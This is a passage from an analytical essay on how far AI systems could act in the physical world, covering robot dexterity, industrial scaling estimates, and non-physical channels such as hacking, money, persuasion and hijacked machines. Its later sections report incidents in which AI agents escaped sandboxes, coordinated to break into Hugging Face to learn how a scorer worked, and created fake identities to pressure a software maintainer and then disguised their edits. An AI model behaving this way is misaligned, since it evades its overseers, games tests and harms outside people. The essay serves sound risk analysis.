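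### Brooks's argument against current training

Brooks published his essay in September 2025, when companies such as Tesla and Figure were planning to train humanoids mostly on videos of people using their hands. Supporters compared this to language models, which learned to write from enormous amounts of text. Brooks argues that the comparison leaves out something essential to the earlier successes.

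Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that engineers had already organised well. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has done the same for touch, and there is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. Training a network on more video therefore doesn't give it the touch information that skilled hands depend on.

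Brooks also doubts that the networks are learning the right thing. Most of them learn which movement to make from the current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and a robot might have to learn to do both. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Video does not record the forces a robot has to produce, so a robot can only learn them indirectly, for instance by trying the movement itself. One reader replied that sceptics had made a similar argument about language. They thought a machine could not learn what words mean without seeing the things the words refer to, yet language models became fluent. This is a good reason to be cautious about declaring any data insufficient, but language models had the advantage of training on text, the same thing they have to produce.

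Another reader suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasound or other sensors in place of touch. Brooks replied that he did not object to such solutions and was arguing against relying on ordinary cameras alone. His argument is therefore considerably narrower than his title. He also has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why it doesn't make humanoids. His evidence about touch comes from independent laboratories, but his ten-year forecast is his own judgement.

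### Results from 2025 and 2026

Brooks mentions a "robot Olympics" proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, a list of everyday chores such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks of this kind by giving its latest model extra training on each one, known as fine-tuning. This shows that cameras and current grippers can do more than the essay suggests, but not that a robot can do such a chore without training for it specifically.

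Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, announced in April 2026, was put to a better test of unfamiliar work. The company had trained it to fold T-shirts with a small robot, then had it fold them with two heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the arms succeeded 80% of the time. That matched the company's expert human operators the first time they used the same arms by remote control.

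A robot running Physical Intelligence's model made several false starts and never quite finished when told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that in an early experiment, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the explanation. The arm did not change, so its hardware did not cause most of those failures. The company also searched its data and found two examples of a robot closing an air fryer, so the model was not starting from nothing.

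General AI models have started to control robots too. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special robot training, to a pair of real robot arms. The model looked at camera images, wrote code to locate objects, and sent commands to the arms. Over 19 tabletop tasks it scored 80.5 points out of 100, compared with 47.75 for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model trained on about ten hours of demonstrations for each training task. The scoring gave partial credit, so these figures are not success rates. Astra also had depth cameras that π0.5 did not use.

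Astra scored full marks for hanging mugs and handing bottles from one arm to the other. No system in the test, including Astra, scored any marks for taking a bowl out of a microwave or unfolding a cloth.

| Result | Outcome | Trials | What was new | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folding T-shirts | 80% success | Number not announced | The robot | None during the task |
| π0.7 using an air fryer | 5%, then 95% with better instructions | Number not announced | The task | Explained the steps |
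| Astra, 19 real tasks | 80.5 of 100 points | Few per task; most allow 3 to 5 points | All tasks, without robot training | None during the task |
| Astra, 42 simulated tasks | 46.7% success | 252 | All tasks, without robot training | None during the task |

Robots in paid work still need people to handle the exceptions. In February 2026 an earlier model, π0.6, ran a robot at a commercial laundry without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In an eight-hour shift, the remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes. A customer that uses the model to pack orders told Physical Intelligence that improvements had meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Such a team makes business sense because one person can watch several robots, but an AI working without people would have to replace that team.

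These results count against a strong version of Brooks's argument, that robots need a rich sense of touch before they can do anything useful. But most of the robots had two-fingered grippers and stood on a fixed or wheeled base, and in most of the tasks an error of a centimetre hardly mattered. None of the robots had to find a loose screw behind a panel by feel. The results therefore don't settle his prediction about humanoids with human-like hands.

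### How many humanoids there are

The market research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Counterpoint Research put the number installed that year at about 16,000. Such estimates differ partly because companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid, and some include machines with wheels. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of which are arms that repeat a fixed motion.

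Scientific American reports that most shipped humanoid robots are still learning in simulators or from human operators. Agility Robotics' Digit, one of the few in commercial service, mainly moves plastic bins in warehouses, which takes strength and balance but not much finger dexterity.

Humanoids are also dangerous to stand next to. They keep their balance with powerful motors, and a falling robot's legs can strike anything nearby. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to move in the same way, so the safety of small models is weak evidence that large ones are safe. He advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot. A reader who appears to work for Agility replied that barriers can separate robots from workers, and expected that within about 24 months there would be a version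 that could safely leave its enclosure. This danger slows the adoption of humanoids around people, but it would matter much less to an AI running a factory with no people in it.

Forecasts of when humanoids will become useful vary widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for robots, called the remaining gap a "few-years-away problem". Six months later, Brooks said it would take more than ten years. Both men have products to sell, and it is too early to tell whether either forecast is right.

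### What a better controller could do with today's machines

If the main problem is software, a superintelligence could make existing robots much more capable without building anything. One way to check is to have people operate the robots by remote control, since the hardware must be capable of any task they can do this way.

The most impressive example comes from surgeons, who have performed millions of operations with the da Vinci robot since 2000, moving small instruments inside a patient from a console across the room. For most of that time, the robot gave them no sense of force, so they learned to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch on the screen. An intelligent controller can evidently make up for a good deal of missing touch. But the robot is expensive, a team has to prepare the room and change the tools, and hospitals have to replace many of the instruments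 after a fixed number of uses.

In the T-shirt experiment, human operators with an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience succeeded only about 80% of the time on arms they had not used before. They would presumably have improved with practice, so this result suggests a lower limit on what ordinary grippers can do.

An AI could also control a robot better than a human operator, who usually watches through cameras, feels little or nothing, and struggles to control individual fingers. A computer can read every joint sensor directly, move ten arms at once and share what one robot learns with all the others. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, and a better planner might have needed fewer movements. But she still had strong, precise fingers and could feel the rest of her hand. A controller can't strengthen a weak gripper or detect a slip that no sensor registers.

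Yuan and colleagues also found direct evidence that the same model can do much more with a better connection to the robot. On 42 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time in an earlier test with another group's software and 46.7% of the time with Yuan and colleagues' software. Some of that gain may come from brief clarifications they added to confusing instructions. Older general models did worse with Yuan and colleagues' software, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.2% of the time. Models that made more errors in interpreting images, locating points or doing geometry tended to do worse, so progress in general AI seems to carry over to robots.

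The gains were uneven, and present models are much better at working out what to do than at carrying it out. Astra succeeded at 80.6% of the simulated tasks that tested memory but only 20.8% of those that tested precision. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports a similar result from another benchmark, where the best model found the target object in 64.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 16.8%. In about half of all attempts, it found the object and still failed the task.

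They are also slow and expensive. Astra took about 43 minutes to reach an average of 25 points out of 100 on the simulated tasks, and each attempt cost about $21 in computing. Faster chips and smaller models could reduce both figures, perhaps quickly, without any change to the robots. Existing robot arms can therefore probably do much more than they do now. Nobody knows how much more, because the best available controllers are still people working through imperfect equipment.

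### Attacking and maintaining

A machine that flies into a target is easier to control than one that has to pick things up. A small drone with four rotors steers by changing the speeds of four motors, whereas a human hand has more than 20 joints and must adjust to whatever it touches. Free flight is also easier to simulate than contact with objects. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that a drone trained mainly in simulation had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It flew an indoor course with known gates, so the result does not show that it could navigate a battlefield, but no robot hand had reached a comparable level of skill at the time.

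An attacking machine also has to work only once. An attacker who sends 100 machines, each with a 50% chance of success, can expect about 50 to succeed and does not need to repair any of them. The clumsiness of robots is therefore a weak reason to dismiss this kind of attack, and the main obstacles are supply, access and defence. It is also a weak reason to dismiss an attack by an AI that takes over vehicles or robots that other people already maintain.

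People also cannot rely on models to refuse harmful requests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that six leading models refused 72% of the harmful requests in one test when they answered in text, but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. The test is more relevant to misuse by people than to a hostile superintelligence, but it suggests that safety training for conversation does not fully carry over to physical action.

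An AI that wanted to survive without people would face a much harder problem, because its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. In a discussion at Understanding AI, a reader quotes a passage saying that few robots could repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Driverless trucks have since reached public roads, but driving involves almost no handling of objects. Repairs remain difficult because every breakdown is different, and equipment may be bent, wet or stuck.

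Suppose that a robot breaks down after every 200 hours of work on average, and that other robots can repair a fraction *q* of breakdowns. It then lasts for an average of

200 / (1 − *q*)

hours before it suffers damage that they cannot fix. If they can repair 90% of breakdowns, that is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks of continuous work. If they can repair 99%, it is 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. The last few unusual repairs matter more than the many routine ones, and they are exactly the repairs for which the robots have the least practice. To last longer as a group, the robots would have to build replacements, which requires mines, refineries and factories that also break down.

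Instead of copying the way people work, a superintelligence could redesign equipment so that robots need less dexterity to handle it. Brooks notes that shippers adopted soft packages partly because suction cups can pick them up easily. An AI could design servers that slide out in one piece and power stations with parts that a simple gripper can replace. But somebody would first have to rebuild the equipment, and until then the AI would depend on human workers. It might get them to cooperate, or it might wait while people built better robots for their own reasons.

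One participant in the same discussion proposes banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers, so that the computers still need people. Another would rather allow repair robots only when an operator supervises them on site. The first replies that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than they could check for a hidden wireless connection, but admits that the ban would have a huge economic cost. The ban would work only if every country followed it, and any country that ignored it would gain cheap labour.

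## How fast machines could build more machines

People who expect a superintelligence to win often accept that it would start with too few robots. They argue that it could have more built, first by human workers and later by the robots themselves, so the shortage would only delay it. Whether that delay is months or decades depends on how fast an industry can grow when the robots it makes also do its work.

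Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this kind of growth an industrial explosion. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the economic argument. A company that keeps buying machines eventually has too few people to run them, so each further machine adds less output. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, a shortage of people would no longer limit production. Robots could extract the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots, and build the power plants and chip factories that further growth would need.

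### From directing people to copying factories

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill discuss a sequence that begins with AI directing human labour, followed by autonomous machines that copy themselves and then atomically precise manufacturing of the kind Drexler proposed.

The first phase needs no better robots than today's. An AI system could tell each worker what to do through an earpiece and watch the result through a head-mounted camera. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee debate how many people this would take. Cotra suggests that a workforce of millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would be far larger, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. For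 example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work would still need someone on site.

Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the speed of each phase in another Forethought essay, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They thought AI-directed workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories using current physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. They suggested that very small machines could copy themselves in days or weeks.

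A payback calculation shows how a figure of about a year could arise. Imagine that a robot costs $100,000, including its share of the factories and mines that supply it. It works 8,000 hours a year at a value of $10 an hour, and upkeep costs $10,000, which leaves $70,000. If the owner continually spends that money on more robots, their number doubles in

0.69 × 100,000 / 70,000 ≈ 1 year

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The prices are invented, and the calculation assumes that money can always buy another robot at the same price. It can't if the parts have sold out.

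Hadshar and Davidson's faster estimate relies partly on experience curves, which describe how much a product's cost falls each time total production doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That means the price fell by about 27% with each doubling. If robots followed the same curve, ten doublings would make them 96% cheaper, and a cheaper robot usually takes less work to copy. But solar capacity took almost three years per doubling, even though solar was one of the most successful industries of the period.

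The other basis for the estimate is biology. Fruit flies can multiply many times over within weeks, so no physical law forbids very fast copying. However, a fly contains no computer chips and eats food that plants have already made, while a robot factory has to start from ore.

### Ten doublings

If a fleet of *N*₀ robots doubles every *T* years, it reaches *N* robots after

*t* = *T* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀)

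years. Going from 100,000 robots to about 100 million is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. That takes ten years if each doubling takes a year, two and a half years if each takes three months, and ten weeks if each takes a week.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Starting from 1,000 robots, reaching 100 million in that time means doubling every 7 to 14 months, which is close to Hadshar and Davidson's yearly figure. Lee and Cotra disagree more about when the doubling will start. Cotra suspects that current humanoids mainly lack good enough software. Lee thinks their bodies also break down too often and lack human dexterity, so he doesn't yet count them as working prototypes. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will be able to maintain and expand themselves without people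 within 10 years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Breakdowns matter so much because a growing fleet also has to replace its losses. If the fleet builds robots at a yearly rate *b*, and each robot lasts *L* years on average, the doubling time is

0.69 / (*b* − 1/*L*)

A fleet of robots that would double every year if none wore out would take 10 years to double ten times. If the robots last five years, it takes 14 years, and if they last two years, it takes about 36. If they last less than about 17 months, the fleet shrinks.

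### When one input grows more slowly

A robot without chips is useless, however many other parts are available. If factories could double the robot fleet every three months, but the supply of an essential input such as chips or electricity grew more slowly, the fleet would grow at full speed only until it used up the spare supply. After that, it would grow only as fast as the supply of that input.

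The table shows how long it takes to go from 100,000 robots to 100 million.

| Robots the input can support at the start | Input doubles every year | Input doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 10 million | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 million | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

If there is enough of the input for 1 million robots and its supply doubles every two years, the fleet reaches the limit set by that supply in less than a year. The remaining growth takes more than 12 years, and faster robot factories would not shorten that time.

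Electricity for the robots themselves would not be the limit at this scale. Figure's humanoid uses a little under half a kilowatt while working, so 100 million of them would draw about 46 gigawatts, a little over 1% of the world's average electricity supply. The computers that control them could need more. At one kilowatt per robot, they would add 100 gigawatts, about twice what the International Energy Agency estimates all data centres used in 2024. Supplying that within a few years would be difficult, because manufacturers of large gas turbines have orders booked years ahead, and a new power line can take longer to permit than to build.

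Chips are a more serious problem. Memory chips were scarce going into 2026 because AI data centres were buying so many. Micron, one of the three largest makers, announced in December 2025 that it would drop its consumer brand to supply larger customers. It had started building a factory in Idaho in 2022 and did not expect chips from it until 2027.

Cotra expects the profits from chips to push companies to automate chip factories, which would let them build more. Lee doubts that routine labour is what limits these factories. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the missing workers knew which settings each machine needed. Cotra answers that developers would already have trained AI systems on that knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable systems could recover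 the rest by trial and error. Her answer is strongest if automation happens while experienced workers are still there to correct mistakes.

New mines can take even longer to open than chip factories. S&P Global estimated in 2024 that American mines took an average of 29 years from discovery to production. Exploration, financing, permits and lawsuits account for much of that time, and a determined government could shorten it. Governments can also create shortages. In April 2025, Elon Musk said China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot.

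The total weight of material would become a problem only later. At 60 kilograms each, 100 million robots would weigh 6 million tonnes, about 0.3% of the steel the world makes in a year. After ten more doublings, about 100 billion robots would weigh as much as three years of steel production. An industry that doubled every three months would reach that number in two and a half years, so natural resources would eventually stop such growth even if nothing else did.

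### What factories could deliver by 2030

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots ordinary factories could make under human management. Denain and Rivière work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In their scenario, robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to replace most manual workers, and demand becomes almost unlimited. They leave out the effects of robots building robots and of a superintelligence directing the work.

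Denain and Rivière found that the tightest limit on humanoid production was the supply of reducers, gear units that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. The model in their calculation needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the roughly 16,000 built in 2025. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers needed. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times under such demand.

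They conclude that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, building 100 million would take another ten years unless production kept growing. Construction would take up much of the first year, since a new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

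Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, which is faster than any of these scenarios requires, but it started from a few hundred robots a year. Denain and Rivière say most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of demand for useful work. Some factory capacity is already unused. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility's factory in Oregon can build more than 10,000 robots a year, while Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500.

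Drone production would be much less constrained, because drones need no reducers and small workshops can assemble them. Manufacturers made about 16 million in 2025, and Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030. A shortage of humanoid joints would therefore do little to stop someone from building armed drones.

### Wartime conversion

Industry has sometimes grown much faster in an emergency. In January 1942, General Motors turned five car plants on the US East Coast into an aircraft division. The aircraft company Grumman supplied the designs and sent sample planes with removable fasteners, so that workers could take them apart and learn how the pieces fitted. The first fighter flew about seven months later, and the division had built more than 13,000 aircraft by the end of the war.

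By Denain and Rivière's count, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, or doubled about every eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, 80,000 Hours suggests that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, although it might take much longer. It guesses that help from a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, partly because the first robots could build more factories around the clock. In a comment on the article on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo uses aircraft as a guide to robots. He recalls, after a quick search, that wartime production of combat planes rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year,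 though he calls his numbers "wild guesses".

Whether car factories could make a billion humanoid robots a year depends on whether one compares robots with cars by weight or by factory space. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, and the same weight of material would make roughly 2 billion humanoids. But Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory produces about as many units per square foot as a car factory, so converting every car factory would give only about 80 million humanoids a year. Better factory design might close much of the gap, but the factories would also need a vast supply of gears and chips.

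General Motors also had advantages that a superintelligence could not count on. Grumman had already tested the aircraft, the plants had skilled workers, and the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. The conversion shows how fast industry can convert when a government, its companies and its workers want the same thing.

### Adoption at human speed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the physical economy, even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. In a guide to their argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. Many limits on a system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. As an example of how institutions delay useful technology, they point out that air traffic control still relies on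 mid-twentieth-century equipment, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their buildings and working methods around small motors on each machine. Narayanan also reports that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

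Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later drew a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on the other people who made up his party, police force and army.

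The history of adoption is good evidence about products that millions of customers have to choose and learn to use, but weaker evidence about a government or company that owns the factories and can order them to expand. The point about external limits doesn't fully answer Forethought either, because an industrial explosion would overcome those limits by building more power stations and chip plants, without relying on a better AI design. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about permission is stronger, because somebody has to give an AI system control of the first factories, and people can refuse to do so.

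### Consent or concealment

An industrial build-up of this size would be hard to hide. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (ten square kilometres) of factory space, about 40,000 construction workers, and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. Gear suppliers would notice the orders, and satellites would photograph the buildings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a relatively gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

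A secret project would have to begin on a much smaller scale. Starting with 100 robots instead of 100,000 adds ten doublings, so reaching 100 million would take five years at three months per doubling, or 20 years at one year per doubling. The project would need to stay hidden for most of that time while buying chips from outside. However, an attacker might need far fewer than 100 million machines, and a small force would be easier to conceal than a whole economy.

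Consent might be easier to get, since a government could want the robots for economic growth or defence, and a company could want the profits. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this kind of expansion, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. If one country waived its permit rules to build faster, its rivals would have a strong reason to do the same.

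Physical limits would probably give people some years in which they could see the factories going up and still withhold chips, power or workers. Each limit would weaken as robots took over the work behind it. Inspectors could count the factories but could not tell from the count whether the AI running them was loyal to the owners. The owners would lose money by stopping, and they would have the most control early on, when the robots still depended on people and seemed least dangerous.

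## Acting without a body: networks, people and hijacked equipment

An AI that had to build its own robots would depend on human workers for years. It could avoid much of that delay by using existing power stations, bank accounts, delivery vans and armies, nearly all of which respond to computers or to people who read computer screens. This possibility is the strongest objection to the idea that a system without a body is harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robot body as only one channel of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators, so a system's possible physical effects depend on which actions each channel permits.

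### Computer networks

Hackers have already caused physical effects from a distance. In December 2015, they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without entering a substation. Engineers restored the supply within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out network attacks without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,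 averaged 16.

A newer version of the same model soon did better, finishing the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computer that runs industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

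These simulations were easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Suppose instead that each step carried an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack. Even an attacker who never made a mistake would complete all 32 steps unnoticed only

0.95^32 ≈ 19%

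of the time. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, the figure would be 72%. Much therefore depends on how quietly a model can work, which AISI had not yet measured. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

About fifty experts met in Washington in July 2025 to discuss this subject. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they agreed that AI had so far improved attackers' existing methods without transforming them, since stolen passwords and deceptive emails still worked well. That description was out of date about a year later. The experts also expected AI to help defenders repair software faster, which would push attackers towards deceiving people.

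### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, although nobody had told them to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software and could reach the internet. The agents found ways to use this server to leave one another messages and to get online.

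Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some put their own tasks at risk to run experiments whose results would help the group. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform.

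The agents did this to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not improve their scores.

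The incident is better evidence of skill and coordination than of strategy. Hundreds of agents divided up difficult work without human direction, but they did so because of a mistake about the scorer, and some obstructed one another. They depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the test runs, but it was slow to realise that it needed to. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The attack on Hugging Face started around 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to the discovery of the agents' role only on 19 and 20 July.

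Some details remain uncertain. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

### Money

An AI with internet access could earn money, steal it or persuade people to donate it. Online theft can yield large sums. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen knowingly sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an AI chatbot that posted on social media and had asked him for funding.

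Money can pay for computing, contractors and equipment, but only if someone is willing to sell. Banks check customers' identities, investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments, and nobody openly sells missiles to anonymous buyers. North Korea can use its government, territory and diplomats to turn stolen cryptocurrency into goods. An AI would need human partners or a convincing company to do the same, so what it could buy would depend largely on how well it could deal with people.

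### Persuading and recruiting people

The best evidence on how well current models persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

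The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

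| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's average result was better than the estimated result for any of the 275 individual human persuaders in these two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the final experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

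The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. But an AI only as persuasive as a champion debater could still talk to a million people at the same time.

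Changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than getting them to betray their employer or country. The participants risked nothing by changing their minds, and a charitable donation is legal and usually small. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The study shows that a model can influence many people slightly, but recruiting an insider requires a far larger change in one person, probably over months and despite training that warns of such approaches.

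An AI agent has tried to manipulate a real person without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

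In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI has found no resulting harm, and says it can't be certain when the agent understood that the people were real. Errors in the instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, though agents sometimes behaved this way even when the task was possible.

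The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but similar pressure has worked before. In 2024, an engineer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a small program found in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of its overworked maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and should share control. The engineer found the code only because he was investigating why logging in took half a second longer than usual. An AI could run many such campaigns at once, each lasting years, and would need only one maintainer to give in.

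Some helpers would not know whom they were helping. North Korean programmers have used stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies, which shows that a worker nobody has met can gain access to internal systems. But the scheme needed people in the United States. Christina Chapman helped the programmers get jobs at more than 300 companies and kept the companies' laptops running in her Arizona home so that the programmers appeared to be in the country. An American court sentenced her to more than eight years in prison in 2025. An AI could probably find people to do such work for money, but each one would be a potential witness.

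### Machines that other people own

In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. One compromised robot could infect others within wireless range through this flaw.

RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, has studied what would happen if an attacker hijacked robots on a large scale. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including driverless cars, drones and household robots, could be "a software update away" from hostile control. The attacker would not need to buy, charge or repair these machines, because their owners already do. If many models share a weakness, an attacker who finds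 it could send them all malicious instructions. An AI on board each robot could then carry out those instructions in varied surroundings without further orders.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. In many places, technicians had to repair the computers in person. A hostile update would probably be harder to undo, but its sender would first have to break into a manufacturer's update system or control the manufacturer. The risk of such an update is one reason Vermeer and colleagues worry about the United States buying most of its robots from China.

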